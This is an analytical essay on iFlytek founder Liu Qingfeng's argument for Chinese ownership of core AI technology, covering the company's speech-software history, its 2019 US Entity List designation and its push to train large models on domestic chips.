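# Liu Qingfeng's case for Chinese self-reliance in core AI technology

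## Liu Qingfeng, iFlytek and the first argument: Chinese speech technology in Chinese hands

Liu Qingfeng is the founder and chairman of iFlytek, a company in Hefei, in eastern China, that began with speech software and now also builds large language models. He is also a deputy to the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Since about 1999 he has argued that China must own the technology its AI depends on. He first argued this about speech technology for the Chinese language, then about patents and algorithms, and more recently about the chips companies use to train large models. He makes this case both as a legislator and as the head of a company that gains if officials believe him.

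An AI system has several layers. From bottom to top, they are the chips and the clusters of machines built from them, the software engineers use to program the chips, the data, the model, and the applications people use. A "full-stack" system covers all of these. Training is the computation that creates a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, on data. Inference means running the finished model to answer a request. Inference is usually easier to move to a new kind of chip than training is, so a company can truthfully say that its product runs on Chinese chips even if it trained the model on American ones. A company's claim to own the "core technology" may therefore be true of only some layers.

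The Chinese policy phrase for the goal is "autonomous and controllable" (自主可控). It refers to technology that China can build, run and improve without a foreign supplier being able to stop it. "Controllable" here means control over supply, not whether an AI system behaves as its makers intend.

### The market of the late 1990s

When Liu was a student at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) in Hefei, the program known for understanding spoken Mandarin was IBM's ViaVoice. Mara Hvistendahl, writing in WIRED in May 2020, traces it to Julian Chen, a Shanghai-born physicist at the company. Chen broke Mandarin into its smallest units of sound and recorded 54 Chinese speakers in New York reading from the *People's Daily*. IBM's laboratory in Beijing added some 300 more speakers. ViaVoice went on sale in China in 1997, and even IBM's rivals installed it on their computers. Dictation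 was appealing because most people typed Chinese by spelling out a syllable in Roman letters and then picking the right character from a list of words that sound the same.

Other foreign companies were close behind. Jiang Tao, who has been at iFlytek since it began, recalled in *Voice of the People* (2018), an interview with the Chinese business school CKGSB, that Intel, Microsoft, Motorola and Toshiba had all set up speech research centres in China and that graduates of the best Chinese institutions went to work in them. He also recalled that the technology stalled after IBM's breakthrough, with recognition accuracy stuck at about 80%, and that the market as a whole did not take off. Patriotic versions of the story tend to leave this out.

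Liu had reason to think he could compete. In 1998 he led the USTC team that won a speech synthesis contest under the 863 Programme, the state plan for high-technology research, according to Huanqiu's *科大讯飞成立18周年 中国AI产业迎来成年礼*, an anniversary article from June 2017. In the same article he recalls that the thought of going abroad to do research for foreign laboratories galled him. China Daily's *Liu Qingfeng, scaling AI peaks one after another* (2020) reports that at 26 he gathered some university friends and raised seed money from USTC. A first company was registered in June 1999, and iFlytek took its lasting form on 30 December.

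By Hvistendahl's account, Kai-Fu Lee, then the head of Microsoft Research Asia, advised against it and told Liu that catching up with the American speech companies would be impossible. The early years partly supported Lee's view. Jiang's team built a "phone internet" that read web pages aloud to callers, and a voice-driven operating system for PCs failed. At a meeting in 2000 somebody proposed moving into real estate, according to a story that Liu later told on Chinese television and that Linda Lew (2018) repeats in *iFlytek’s Journey from the Bottom to the Top of China’s Voice AI Industry*. Liu answered that anyone who did not believe in speech could leave. The telecommunications company Huawei, which met iFlytek at a technology fair, became its first large customer, and iFlytek turned its first profit in 2004. Its shares began trading in Shenzhen on 12 May 2008, according to *财务报表附注*, the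 notes to its 2024 accounts.

### The argument, step by step

Liu's first case for self-reliance has three premises: a people's spoken language is a national asset, foreign companies held the technology for processing spoken Chinese around 1999, and Chinese researchers could build that technology better. The conclusion is that Chinese companies should build and own it.

Liu's own wording comes mostly from interviews and profiles from 2017 to 2020, when he was already successful and looking back. iFlytek's *首次公开发行股票招股意向书* (2008), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, is a useful check on these later accounts. It was written to sell shares, so it is hardly neutral, but it records what the company was willing to put in writing at the time.

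Liu's premise about language, as Hvistendahl quotes him, is that "voice is the foundation of culture and the symbol of a nation." The importance of a language to its speakers doesn't by itself show that they need to own the technology for it. IBM's program made it easier for Chinese users to write their own language, and a man from Shanghai had designed it. Foreign ownership does harm only if something else goes wrong, such as the owner cutting off supply, overcharging or neglecting the product. Looking back, Liu chose the first of these. He said many people thought that foreign companies "had us by the throat", the image behind the Chinese expression for a chokepoint (卡脖子).

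In 2008 iFlytek made a milder complaint, that the multinationals treated Chinese speech as a supplement to their main markets and put limited effort into applications and sales. Such neglect is a good reason for a local competitor to enter a market, but much less reason to fear dependence. The prospectus does touch on national security. It lists defence among the uses of speech technology and cites a 2007 government guide that ties Chinese-language software to state security. Yet its chapter on business risks, which covers unpaid bills, tax breaks, the power of telecom operators, piracy and departing engineers, does not warn that a foreign supplier might withdraw, even though iFlytek's speech recognition for telephone networks ran on core software from Nuance, a US company.

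### Who held the market

The premise that foreign companies held the technology is better supported for speech recognition, which turns speech into text, than for speech synthesis, which reads text aloud. Hvistendahl and iFlytek both report that IBM plainly led in recognition. In synthesis, iFlytek's figures fit poorly with its story that Chinese companies won the market back from foreigners.

The figures, which iFlytek printed in its prospectus, come from CCID Consulting, a Chinese research firm. They put the company's share of the Chinese synthesis market at 73.2% in 2000, 66.6% at its lowest in 2005, and 73.4% in 2006. But iFlytek had registered only in the last days of 1999. It seems far more likely that there was hardly any market in 2000 than that iFlytek took nearly three quarters of it from some of the world's largest technology companies within a year. Huanqiu reports that iFlytek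 earned next to nothing in its first year, and its synthesis platform for telecom networks did not appear until 2001. Foreign laboratories may well have led the research, but as a description of sales, "winning back" fits dictation, where IBM had a popular product, better than synthesis, where iFlytek had its success.

In 2008 the 70% figure applied only to speech synthesis. The company claimed over 60% of the whole Chinese speech market, and synthesis alone could account for that, since it made up 83.3% of the market in 2006 and iFlytek's 73.4% share of it comes to about 61% of the total. By 2013 Liu's speaker biography, Boao Forum for Asia's *刘庆峰* (2013), credited him with more than 70% of the "mainstream" Chinese speech market, without defining the term. In 2020 Hvistendahl found the company claiming 70% of the Chinese voice market with no qualifier. The figure is best read as iFlytek's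 own claim, applied to a more broadly defined market over time while the percentage stayed about the same.

The business of licensing speech software to other companies was also small, bringing iFlytek 45 million yuan in 2007, or 22% of its revenue. About 61% came from installing and maintaining computer systems for schools, telecom operators and government offices, mostly in its home province of Anhui. But speech products were far more profitable, and together with the applications iFlytek built for particular industries, they earned three quarters of its gross profit.

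### Could Chinese researchers do it better?

In speech synthesis, the evidence for Liu's argument is strong. A state evaluation in 2004 scored systems on a five-point scale of naturalness, on which 4 stood for an ordinary person speaking clearly and 5 for a national broadcaster. iFlytek's system came first on every measure and was the first to reach 4.0. By the end of 2006, the company reported a score of 4.3 for its newest version. The Blizzard Challenge is a better test than a domestic contest because it is international and asks each team to build a synthetic voice from the same recordings, which listeners then judge. iFlytek reported first place in 2006 and again in 2007. The Boao Forum for Asia counted seven straight years of wins by 2013, and Huanqiu counted eleven by 2017, with the research arms of IBM and Microsoft among the teams beaten.

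These contests were in English synthesis, so the wins show that a team from Hefei could beat leading foreign laboratories in their own language. That is evidence of talent, but it does little to support the claim that each nation's language needs its own engineers. It also undercuts one reason for keeping Chinese speech technology in Chinese hands, that native speakers will naturally do it best. If a Chinese team can produce the best English voice, an American company can in principle produce the best Chinese dictation, and in 1997 one did.

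Liu's case was weakest in speech recognition. From the end of 2003, iFlytek offered telecom customers a package of speech synthesis and recognition. It had written the synthesis software itself, but for recognition it designed the application and tuned the results around Nuance's engine. The two companies had been partners since 2001 and opened a joint laboratory in 2005. Nuance's recognition was also used in one of iFlytek's growing businesses, which let callers choose a ringback tune by saying the name of a song. iFlytek estimated from CCID's figures that it sold more than half of the recognition products in China, but the engine was American. Its own recognition software, for phones and other small devices, was only just reaching the market in 2007.

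The prospectus repeatedly uses the phrase "independent intellectual property" (自主知识产权), which means owning the code that one has written. This helps to explain how the company could accept its dependence on others, since a company can own all the code it has written and still depend on somebody else for the rest.

### Public money and foreign partners

iFlytek was at first mostly publicly owned. Three state-owned or state-controlled investors in Anhui put in 30.6 million yuan at the end of 1999 and received 51% of the shares. With the stakes of a USTC company and another state investor, public bodies held about 68%, while Liu held 13.7%. Private Chinese investors soon diluted these holdings. The conglomerate Fosun became the largest shareholder in 2000, and an investment company from the Lenovo group bought in the following year. Public support continued in other forms. Non-recurring gains,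 which iFlytek describes as mainly government grants, were 52% of net profit in 2005 and 15% in 2007, and the company warned investors that its results could suffer if the support weakened. The state-owned operator China Mobile later took a stake, which stood at 10.01% at the end of 2023, according to a company filing in the China Securities Journal (2024).

iFlytek's public support does not refute the claim about talent. The United States government also paid for speech research through its defence research agency, as noted in the prospectus. But iFlytek's success is evidence of what able researchers can do with patient public shareholders and steady grants, and it gives little indication of whether they would have managed on the market alone.

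In practice, Liu also worked with foreign companies. At the end of 2001 Intel agreed to buy 2.86% of iFlytek for 4.3 million yuan, and in April 2004 it agreed to sell the stake to Liu and his former supervisor, Wang Renhua, for the same sum. Intel had also tested iFlytek's telecom speech synthesis platform, alongside Huawei, before its launch. In 2005 Microsoft, whose research chief in Asia had warned Liu off, opened a technology centre in Hefei with iFlytek. The centre used iFlytek's speech technology to build applications on Microsoft's software.

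Intel's stake is easy to square with Liu's argument, since a nationalist can accept foreign money from a shareholder who holds only 2.86% and controls nothing. The reliance on Nuance is harder to reconcile, because the owner of an engine inside a product that customers already use has real power over the seller. Liu would later describe that kind of power as a hand at the throat. He may have seen the arrangement as a stopgap, which would fit with the company's work on its own recognition software at the time, including in a joint laboratory at Tsinghua University. But the arrangement lasted for years, and the company presented its tie with Nuance as a strength in its prospectus.

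iFlytek remained open to foreign collaboration after its stock market listing. In 2018 it signed a five-year research agreement with the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which MIT ended early, in 2020. iFlytek's software also still ran on foreign technology. The pocket translator that Hvistendahl tried in the autumn of 2019, which could translate an eighth-century Chinese couplet into graceful English, used a Snapdragon chip from the American company Qualcomm. That October the US government put iFlytek on its Entity List, a trade blacklist.

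## The US trade blacklist of 2019 and the claim to own the core technology

In October 2019 the US Commerce Department added iFlytek to the Entity List, a register of organisations that nobody may supply with American goods, software or technology without a government licence. Liu answered that the listing could do little damage because the company owned its core technology. Whether he was right depends a good deal on what he counted as core technology.

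### How the list works

*Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), the Bureau of Industry and Security rule that listed iFlytek, took effect on 9 October. Under it, suppliers need a licence for everything that falls under US export regulations. Officials refuse most items by default but judge a few categories, including some medical products, case by case. According to the rule, officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, can add a name to the list by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

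The rule reaches well beyond advanced chips. *U.S. Department of Commerce Adds 28 Chinese Entities to the Entity List* (2019), a note to clients from the law firm Covington, explains that even ordinary commercial goods need a licence. So do most products made outside the United States if more than 25% of their value is American content that would itself need a licence to go to China. Below that share, foreign-made products with American parts usually remain legal to sell to a listed company. The restrictions do not extend automatically to unlisted subsidiaries. *Chinese AI Company iFlyTek Asks U.S. to Lift Export Ban* (Ding, 2020) reports that in February 2020 iFlytek had to ask Washington, through a US law firm, for an exemption even to buy American medical supplies and donate them to areas hit by the coronavirus.

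Still, a listing does not necessarily stop all trade. *Understanding the Entities Listing in the Context of U.S.-China AI Competition*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that much depends on how freely the Commerce Department grants licences. The department had given Huawei, which was already on the list, a general licence that let much of its American business continue.

### The grounds, and Liu's denial

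The rule covered 28 Chinese organisations: 20 police bodies in Xinjiang, in the far west, and eight technology companies. Officials found that they had "been implicated in human rights violations and abuses" in a campaign of mass detention and high-technology surveillance against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. The officials gave this reason for all 28 together and set out no evidence specific to iFlytek.

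Journalists and campaigners had already published some evidence of iFlytek's work with Chinese police. *Risky partner* (Harney, 2019), a Reuters investigation, cited a 2016 procurement notice that named an iFlytek subsidiary as sole supplier of 25 "voiceprint" systems to the police in Kashgar, a city in Xinjiang. A voiceprint records the features that make a person's voice recognisable, so police with a database of voiceprints can identify a speaker in recorded calls. In 2017 another subsidiary signed an agreement with Xinjiang's prison administration to cooperate on interpreting speech and translating judicial documents. Reuters could not confirm that iFlytek had fulfilled the Kashgar contract, but eight Chinese police departments and the Ministry of Public Security confirmed that they had used the company's voiceprint technology.

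Human Rights Watch had also reported in *China voice biometric collection threatens privacy* (2017) that iFlytek was the designated supplier of such systems to police bureaus in Xinjiang and Anhui. It noted that Liu had urged the authorities at the 2014 session of the National People's Congress to build the police voice database faster, in the name of national security.

In a short denial on 5 November, Liu told Reuters that iFlytek had strong internal controls and would not infringe users' privacy or human rights (Goh, Sun and Ruwitch, 2019, *After U.S. blacklisting, iFlytek chief says firm will stick to law*). He promised good conduct but did not address the contracts. He also told his staff that the company would appeal to the US authorities. Any appeal seems to have failed so far, since SpyLedger, a website that keeps dossiers on surveillance companies, still showed the listing as active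 in mid-2026.

A year after the listing, Liu called it an excuse to hold back Chinese companies that were expanding abroad, according to Global Times' *iFlyTek largely unaffected by US blacklisting* (2020). The CSIS analysts thought the listing was mainly about Xinjiang but also suited the Trump administration's broader aim of protecting US interests in AI. The timing at least partly supports their reading, since Human Rights Watch had raised the police contracts two years before the listing.

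Duan Dawei, a senior iFlytek executive, later went further than Liu. In *AI companies in China aim for innovation despite U.S. restrictions*, a 2024 report for the US broadcaster NPR, Inskeep asked him whether the company worked with the police or intelligence agencies, and Duan said no. iFlytek's summary of its 2019 annual report (科大讯飞, 2020) contradicts him. In it, the company describes "smart policing" products and claims customers among the police, prosecutors, courts and state security. The company's legal and policing business brought in 1.33 billion yuan in 2019, 13% of revenue.

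### What Liu claimed to own

In a letter to staff on the day the rule took effect, Liu wrote that all of iFlytek's core AI technology came from its own research and that the company held the intellectual property. "We will not be strangled," he wrote, as translated in the South China Morning Post's *AI company iFlyTek says growth is healthy in spite of US blacklist* (2019). According to researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies security and technology, Liu also wrote that iFlytek had prepared a contingency plan and that "no power can stop us".

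Later that month he gave a more detailed and less reassuring account. Ma (2019), in *iFlytek banking on third-party developers for platform growth*, reports that Liu said iFlytek was already training its AI on domestic servers and cloud platforms, had stocked up on US chips, and was working with Chinese suppliers on replacements. When Reuters asked him in November whether iFlytek had many US suppliers, he replied "Not many" and repeated that the company had developed its core technologies itself.

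In April 2020 iFlytek told shareholders that it had quickly switched to a non-American supply chain, most of it Chinese. Yet according to Global Times, Liu told reporters that October that some of iFlytek's translators used Qualcomm communications modules and some of its in-car products used US chips. He said the company had stockpiled these parts because the US action against Huawei had made Chinese companies wary.

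These accounts are easiest to reconcile if iFlytek was using parts it had bought before the listing. It may also have been using "non-American" in a legal sense. Duan, then the finance chief, told an April briefing that the company had reviewed all its purchases and switched suppliers in line with the jurisdiction of the Entity List, according to *營收百億後今年Q1首虧 科大訊飛* (2020), from the Chinese financial news service 格隆匯. Because of the 25% threshold, a supply chain can comply with the rule and still contain American parts.

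### Owning software and controlling hardware

Throughout these statements, Liu uses "core technology" to mean algorithms that iFlytek's own engineers developed and the intellectual property in them. An owner of intellectual property can stop others from copying the work and can keep using it without anyone's permission, but cannot require a supplier to sell it chips. To control its hardware, a company must be able to keep getting processors even when a foreign government objects.

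A company can write all of its own speech software and still depend on American chips. It may train its recognition model on American processors, run the finished model on servers that contain more of them, and sell a pocket translator with an American chip inside. If the US government refuses the export licences, the company keeps its code and its existing machines keep working, so its customers may notice nothing for a while. But it can no longer replace failed processors, add machines to train a bigger model, or build more translators once its stock of chips runs out. It can switch to other processors if somebody makes good enough ones and its engineers adapt the software to them. Owning the code makes the switch easier because nobody can forbid the changes, but the company still needs a supplier of processors.

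So Liu could truthfully say both that iFlytek owned its core technology and that it needed American chips, but owning the technology did not guarantee that nobody could cripple the company.

If iFlytek had still depended on Nuance's speech recognition engine in 2019, as it did in the 2000s, Nuance would have needed a licence to supply a new version after the listing. Liu's statements imply that iFlytek's own software had fully replaced the engine by then. If so, owning that software protected the company from this restriction, and his old argument for building Chinese speech technology proved right, though only for the speech software.

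Some Chinese commentators quickly noticed the remaining weakness. CSET's researchers cite a technology writer, Tie Liu, who wrote on 9 October that Chinese AI companies relied on specialised chips from the American designer Nvidia, which were better than Chinese ones. The newspaper Securities Times went further, warning in a post that many Chinese companies had built their algorithms on top of American ones. The post was about the industry in general, so it does not show that iFlytek had done this, but it raises a problem for Liu's definition even in software. Both writers expected the ban to push China towards making its own AI chips, after what Tie Liu called a "very painful" adjustment.

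### What "domestic servers" could mean

The remark about domestic servers sounds like an answer to this worry, since training is harder than inference to move to new chips. But people often call a server domestic because a Chinese company built it, even if its processors are foreign. Nvidia was the second-largest supplier in 2019 to Inspur, a major Chinese maker of AI servers, and accounted for nearly 8% of its purchasing budget, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Inspur and 27 other Chinese entities added to U.S. trade blacklist*. A company could train a model in Hefei on Inspur machines with American processors and truthfully say that it used domestic servers. A cloud platform, where the customer rents somebody else's machines, could also be called domestic while running on American processors.

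Chinese alternatives were also very new. Huawei released the Atlas 900, a training cluster built from thousands of its own Ascend chips, on 18 September 2019 (Global Times, *Huawei launches ‘fastest’ AI cluster, challenging Google in computing*, 2019). The leading training clusters at the time came from Google and Nvidia, according to Shine (2019), a Shanghai news site. Liu spoke only about five weeks after Huawei's release, so he is unlikely to have meant the Atlas 900 when he said that iFlytek "already" trained on domestic servers.

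He did not specify the processors, but they were most likely at least partly American, since he mentioned a stockpile of US chips in the same remarks. By 2023 he was complaining that Nvidia held down China's computing power, according to the Taiwanese article *NVIDIA AI GPU 對手來了* (2023).

### Did the listing do little harm?

Liu predicted that the listing would have no significant effect on the company's operations. iFlytek's 2019 results offer only limited support for this, because more than nine months of the year came before the listing. Revenue rose 27% to 10.08 billion yuan and net profit rose 51% to 819 million. The profit forecast that iFlytek published on 10 October, which newspapers reported alongside Liu's letter, covered only January to September and used a flattering measure of profit that included one-off items. The third-quarter report, 科大讯飞 (2019), put net profit for those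 nine months at 374 million yuan, but only 70 million without those items.

The last quarter of 2019 is a fairer test. Revenue in that quarter, calculated by subtracting the first nine months from the full-year figures, was about 33% higher than a year earlier, compared with growth of 24% in the preceding nine months. A shortage of parts or costlier replacements would probably show first in devices such as translators and voice recorders, but sales of these devices grew 44% over the whole year and their gross margin rose slightly. This supports Liu's case, at least for the first three months of the listing, when it did not visibly hurt sales.

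There was little reason to expect that it would. The broker Huachuang Securities put iFlytek's overseas sales at under 1% of the total, and the company had its stock of American parts to draw on. Revenue from Chinese schools, courts and city governments reflects demand at home. Investors can learn very little from it about what it cost to replace suppliers, or about which models iFlytek's researchers might have trained with more American chips.

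In the first three months of 2020, iFlytek's revenue fell 28% and it lost 131 million yuan. The company blamed the pandemic, which had kept its staff from installing products at customers' sites. That explanation is plausible, so the quarter's results don't show whether Liu's prediction was right.

The clearest damage was to iFlytek's research ties. Under the five-year agreement of 2018, the company was helping to fund three MIT projects, on health care, speech recognition and more human-like AI. Two days after the rule took effect, MIT was reviewing the relationship, according to AP's *MIT reviews partnerships with blacklisted Chinese tech firms* (2019). MIT ended the agreement in 2020. The Washington Times (2020) quoted Maria Zuber, MIT's vice-president for research, on the university's concerns about national security, economic security and human rights. When NPR asked Gregory Allen of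 CSIS whether the listing had harmed iFlytek's business, he said yes and gave the MIT partnership as his example.

The listing was probably not the only cause. American universities were already backing away from Chinese technology companies. Harney reports that Rutgers Business School and iFlytek ended their research agreement in February 2019, eight months before the listing, and that MIT announced a break with the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE that April. The direct loss of technology may have been small. MIT's researchers could publish their results openly, and one of them told Reuters that iFlytek had no exclusive access to his. But iFlytek lost its link with a leading laboratory and some of the standing that came with it.

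Liu told China Daily that the restrictions would be a challenge in the short term but a "strategic opportunity" for Chinese industry in the long run. The CSIS analysts partly agreed. They thought China had long been determined to end its dependence on US technology and would have kept trying whatever Washington did, but that the listing would probably speed up the effort. They doubted that this would end the dependence much sooner. Only 16% of the semiconductors used in China were made there, and Chinese companies made just half of those. Even Chinese experts thought that catching up in chip production would take at least ten years. The analysts wrote that China was spending heavily on memory chips and factories but had made comparatively little effort to replace the most advanced American processors, including the graphics chips that AI companies use for training.

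## What "autonomous and controllable" means for large models

iFlytek began to fill this gap in October 2023, when it and Huawei opened Feixing No. 1, a cluster for training large models on Huawei's Ascend chips. Three years later Liu had made such training the test of whether a company controls its AI at all. In 2019 he had thought it enough to own the algorithms. By October 2026 he was saying that a model is truly autonomous and controllable only if its developer trained it on Chinese chips.

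### The four layers

Liu set out his standard in an interview with the newspaper National Business Daily on 22 October 2026, the day of iFlytek's annual developer conference. The bottom layer is computing power, where a company must use Chinese chips both to train and to run its model. The company must also have full command of its algorithms and be able to keep improving them. It must do its own data engineering, which means collecting, cleaning and managing its training data instead of simply distilling other models (training a new model on their outputs). Finally, it must be able to combine hardware and software into products for particular industries.

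Only the requirement on chips has a clear yes or no answer. Command of the algorithms is a matter of degree, and so is independence in data, since Liu objects only to relying on distillation alone. His own engineers used a method related to distillation to train the small model Spark X2.6-4B, with an algorithm that chose "teacher" models for it to learn from, according to China Science Daily's report on the iFlytek conference. The teachers are presumably iFlytek's own larger models, in which case the company doesn't depend on anyone else for them.

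Liu's definition requires industry products, which have little to do with dependence on foreign suppliers. A laboratory that sells nothing to schools or hospitals could still train models without anybody's permission, but it wouldn't meet the definition. iFlytek, whose business depends on such products, does. The definition also doesn't cover what the chips themselves depend on. A chip designed in China may still need foreign memory or factory equipment, which a foreign government can also block.

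### Phrases that sound alike

English reports often confuse "autonomous and controllable" with "self-developed". TweakReviews' *Chinese AI company trains LLMs at Huawei*, a translated article on a 2024 launch, reports that Liu called for "self-developed, controllable" infrastructure. But a model is self-developed if the company's own engineers designed it, even if they used American chips.

An open-source model is not necessarily autonomous either. Anyone can download its weights, the parameters set during training, but it may still depend on foreign chips. In *仅靠模型突破成就不了AI大产业*, 朱 and 姜 (2026), who work at a Chinese research institute for the industrial internet, warn that Chinese models may attract developers worldwide while the chips, code libraries, programming tools and community platforms remain foreign.

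Liu treats "safe and trustworthy" as a separate requirement. In 人民日报's *科大讯飞刘庆峰：在自主可控的技术底座上持续创新，推动安全可信AI应用* (2026), he writes that designers should decide which data a system may use, which actions a person must confirm, which judgements a professional must review and how to trace mistakes. A model that runs entirely on Chinese chips could still fail to meet any of these requirements.

He is less careful when he sells the product. At the October conference he presented a "full-stack autonomous and controllable" model, split between the user's device and the cloud, as the answer to customers' fear of leaks. Sensitive files stay on the device, and only harder tasks go to the cloud. Keeping the files on the device does protect them, but that protection doesn't depend on whether the processor is Chinese or American.

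"Controllable" in this sense has little to do with the fear that people might lose control of AI. In the National Business Daily interview, Liu said that AI currently has no real self-awareness and that a complete loss of control has no basis in fact so far, though he would not rule it out for the future. He said that systems that seem to rewrite their own code do so on human instructions and within limits that people have set.

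He considers jobs the more urgent matter. He expects that within five years, or ten at most, 10% to 20% of people could produce everything society needs. He suggested a three-day week, a four-hour day and perhaps paying people to keep fit or sing well, and said that his leading proposal to the legislature in 2026 concerned a social safety net. His reassurance about control relies largely on AI's lack of self-awareness, which is a weak argument because a system can do things its operators never wanted without being self-aware. He did acknowledge that people could use a very strong, unrestricted model to break into computer systems or steal a bank's secrets.

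### The argument for training on Chinese chips

Liu starts from the fact that a foreign government can cut off the supply of foreign chips. A company that runs its models on Chinese chips but trains them on foreign ones still depends on that supply. Chinese chips will become good at training only if companies train on them, so some companies must accept slower and more expensive training now.

Recent US policy supports his starting point. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with earlier limits on sales to China, but in April 2025 the Trump administration restricted the H20 too. iFlytek promptly announced that training entirely on Huawei's technology had improved its growth prospects, according to The Star's *No need for Nvidia* (2025). Washington eased the restriction in July, which helped Nvidia's customers but gave them little reason to rely on the chip in their plans.

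Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, the US has required a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The same month, The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

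Liu's claim about inference needs more qualification. Chinese laboratories have built strong models on American hardware. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that it had trained V3, the basis of its R1 model, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Such models don't stop working when exports stop, and many of them also run on Chinese chips. iFlytek's developer platform, which uses Chinese computing power, offers more than 50 open models, including DeepSeek's, according to 科大讯飞's *2025年年度报告* (2026). A hospital that only wants to use a model is therefore fairly safe if exports stop. Developers who want to build the next model are the ones who depend on American hardware, and Moonshot's reported fears suggest that their dependence is serious.

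A team can also use Chinese chips for only part of a model's training. Global Times' *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model based on fully domestic computing* (2026) reports that a team led by the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute used Huawei's Ascend 910C chips for the post-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Post-training refines a model after the long first stage of training, so a team can improve an existing model on Chinese chips without repeating that stage. Someone still has to supply the base model.

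Liu has a good point about software for Chinese chips. In 钛媒体's *科大讯飞刘庆峰：讯飞星火X2.6全国产算力训练，押注端侧模型"绕开"封锁*, he explains that when one company publishes an improvement for Nvidia chips, others can run the code at once. Chinese chips have a different architecture, and engineers keep hitting problems nobody has seen before. If ten companies shared that work, he says, each would pay roughly a tenth of what one company pays alone. TweakReviews quotes Li Yangwei, a technical consultant in Beijing, who saw the same weakness. He gave Huawei a "minimal" chance of catching up with Nvidia unless it could build a comparable developer community.

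Chipmakers can do some of this work themselves. A news round-up printed beside 朱 and 姜's article describes how Huawei trains its openPangu models on Ascend. But a chipmaker's engineers know their own product unusually well, so outside customers are more likely to find its faults.

The argument does not settle who should pay. Every Chinese laboratory would gain from better Chinese chips, but each gains most by using Nvidia chips for as long as it can while a competitor does the early work. Liu seems well aware of this. At the conference, he asked, "If everyone used domestic computing power, what would I have to be afraid of?"

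iFlytek's own decision was also less free than he makes it sound. In 2025 he described it as probably the only Chinese developer that "insisted on using domestic chips". Jiang, in *Tech war*, a South China Morning Post article, points out that the company had been barred from buying advanced US chips since 2019.

### From Feixing No. 1 to Spark X2.6

iFlytek released the first version of Spark, its family of large language models, in May 2023, five months before it opened Feixing No. 1. The 2025 annual report nevertheless defines Spark as a model launched on 6 May 2023 and trained on a fully domestic cluster. The definition in iFLYTEK's *2024 Annual Report* does not mention chips. The later wording probably describes what Spark became rather than how it began.

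Liu says iFlytek used Feixing No. 1 to train Spark 4.0, which came out in June 2024. In January 2025 the company added X1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. Engineers train such a model partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and they adjust its parameters to favour the attempts that succeed. The chips must therefore keep switching between running the model and updating it. The trade news site 爱集微 lists this switching among the problems that iFlytek and Huawei had to solve.

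X1.5 followed in November 2025. It has 293 billion parameters but uses only about 30 billion at a time, because its "mixture of experts" design divides the model into many parts and sends each piece of text through only a few of them. This greatly reduces the calculation needed, but the chips must still hold the whole model in memory and pass data quickly among themselves, and Chinese chips are weakest in memory and bandwidth.

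X2 came out in February 2026, and X2.6 followed in October. X2.6 can take in a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once, enough for a long programming task or a large pile of documents. Liu said that such jobs at first did not fit on the chips or train properly. The solution was to sort tasks by length and allocate computing power accordingly, which by his figures made training on very long texts four times as efficient. 界面's *要“用得起”也要“用得好”，科大讯飞为行业重算AI“成本账* (2026), a rather promotional article, reports that solving the basic problems took two or three training runs.

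It also reports that iFlytek has tuned large-model training for chips from two other Chinese companies, Cambricon and Hygon. This matters because a company that could train only on Huawei's Ascend chips would have replaced its dependence on Nvidia with dependence on Huawei.

X2.6 is the same size as X1.5, released a year earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly ten times as many. Liu says iFlytek won't make its cloud model very large because Chinese computing power is limited. He puts more hope in small models that run on phones, cars and robots, because iFlytek has enough chips to train those. The company says its 4-billion-parameter model can handle 41.9% of "agent" tasks, in which a model uses tools to get something done, compared with 12.8% for comparable models. Focusing on small models may well be good business, but it is partly a way around the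 limits of the chips.

### What the efficiency figures measure

In 2025 Liu admitted that using Chinese chips added about three months to the development of a model. He also said that the training efficiency of the Ascend 910B relative to Nvidia's A800 had risen from 25% at the end of 2024 to 73%, as Jiang reports. Trivium China's *iFlyTek announces reasoning model trained entirely on domestic chips* (2025) traces his remarks on efficiency to an earnings call on 22 April.

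Pandaily's later report, *iFlytek Unveils "Spark X1.5" Deep Reasoning Model* (2025), gives a rise from 25% to 84% but calls it "reasoning efficiency" and names no baseline. The Chinese word 推理 can mean either reasoning or inference, so "reasoning" could easily be a mistranslation. The 25% starting point matches Liu's comparison with the A800, so 84% is most likely an update of his 73%.

Taibo's *IFlytek releases Spark X1.5 deep reasoning model* (2025) reports that training efficiency for mixture-of-experts models is over 93% of that achieved by international competitors. KrASIA's *iFlytek unveils Spark X1.5 model* uses the same 93% to describe the model's performance, which is a different measure from training efficiency.

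If the percentages mean speed relative to the same number of A800s, a job that takes 30 days on the Nvidia chips would take 120 days at 25% (30 ÷ 0.25), about 41 at 73%, and about 36 at 84%. The delay shrinks from three months to less than a week. Liu's "three months" would then fit the old efficiency much better than the new one, unless it also covers the time engineers spend adapting their software.

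Other companies define "efficiency" differently. The chipmaker Moore Threads reports that its cluster reaches 60% when training ordinary models and 40% when training mixture-of-experts models, according to 环球网. These figures are the share of the chips' theoretical computing power used to train the model. A slow chip can score well on this measure, so the figures can't be compared with iFlytek's 84%.

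Even comparisons with Nvidia vary widely from task to task. In June 2024 Wang Tao, the chief operating officer of a Huawei-linked innovation centre, said that the Ascend 910B achieved 80% to 120% of the performance of Nvidia's A100 in some training tests. Half a year later Liu put the 910B at 25% of the performance of the A800, a version of the A100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for China. Both men may have been right if the tests covered routine training and Liu was referring to the reinforcement learning behind X1, which was new to the platform.

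That would also help to explain Liu's remarks to National Business Daily in October 2026. He said a complex mathematical task that takes a month to verify on Nvidia cards may take half a year to get to 80% on Chinese ones. At 84% of Nvidia's speed, a month's work should take about 36 days, so slower chips can't account for most of the delay. Much of the time presumably goes into rewriting code and finding faults, and Liu blamed the lack of shared tools for training.

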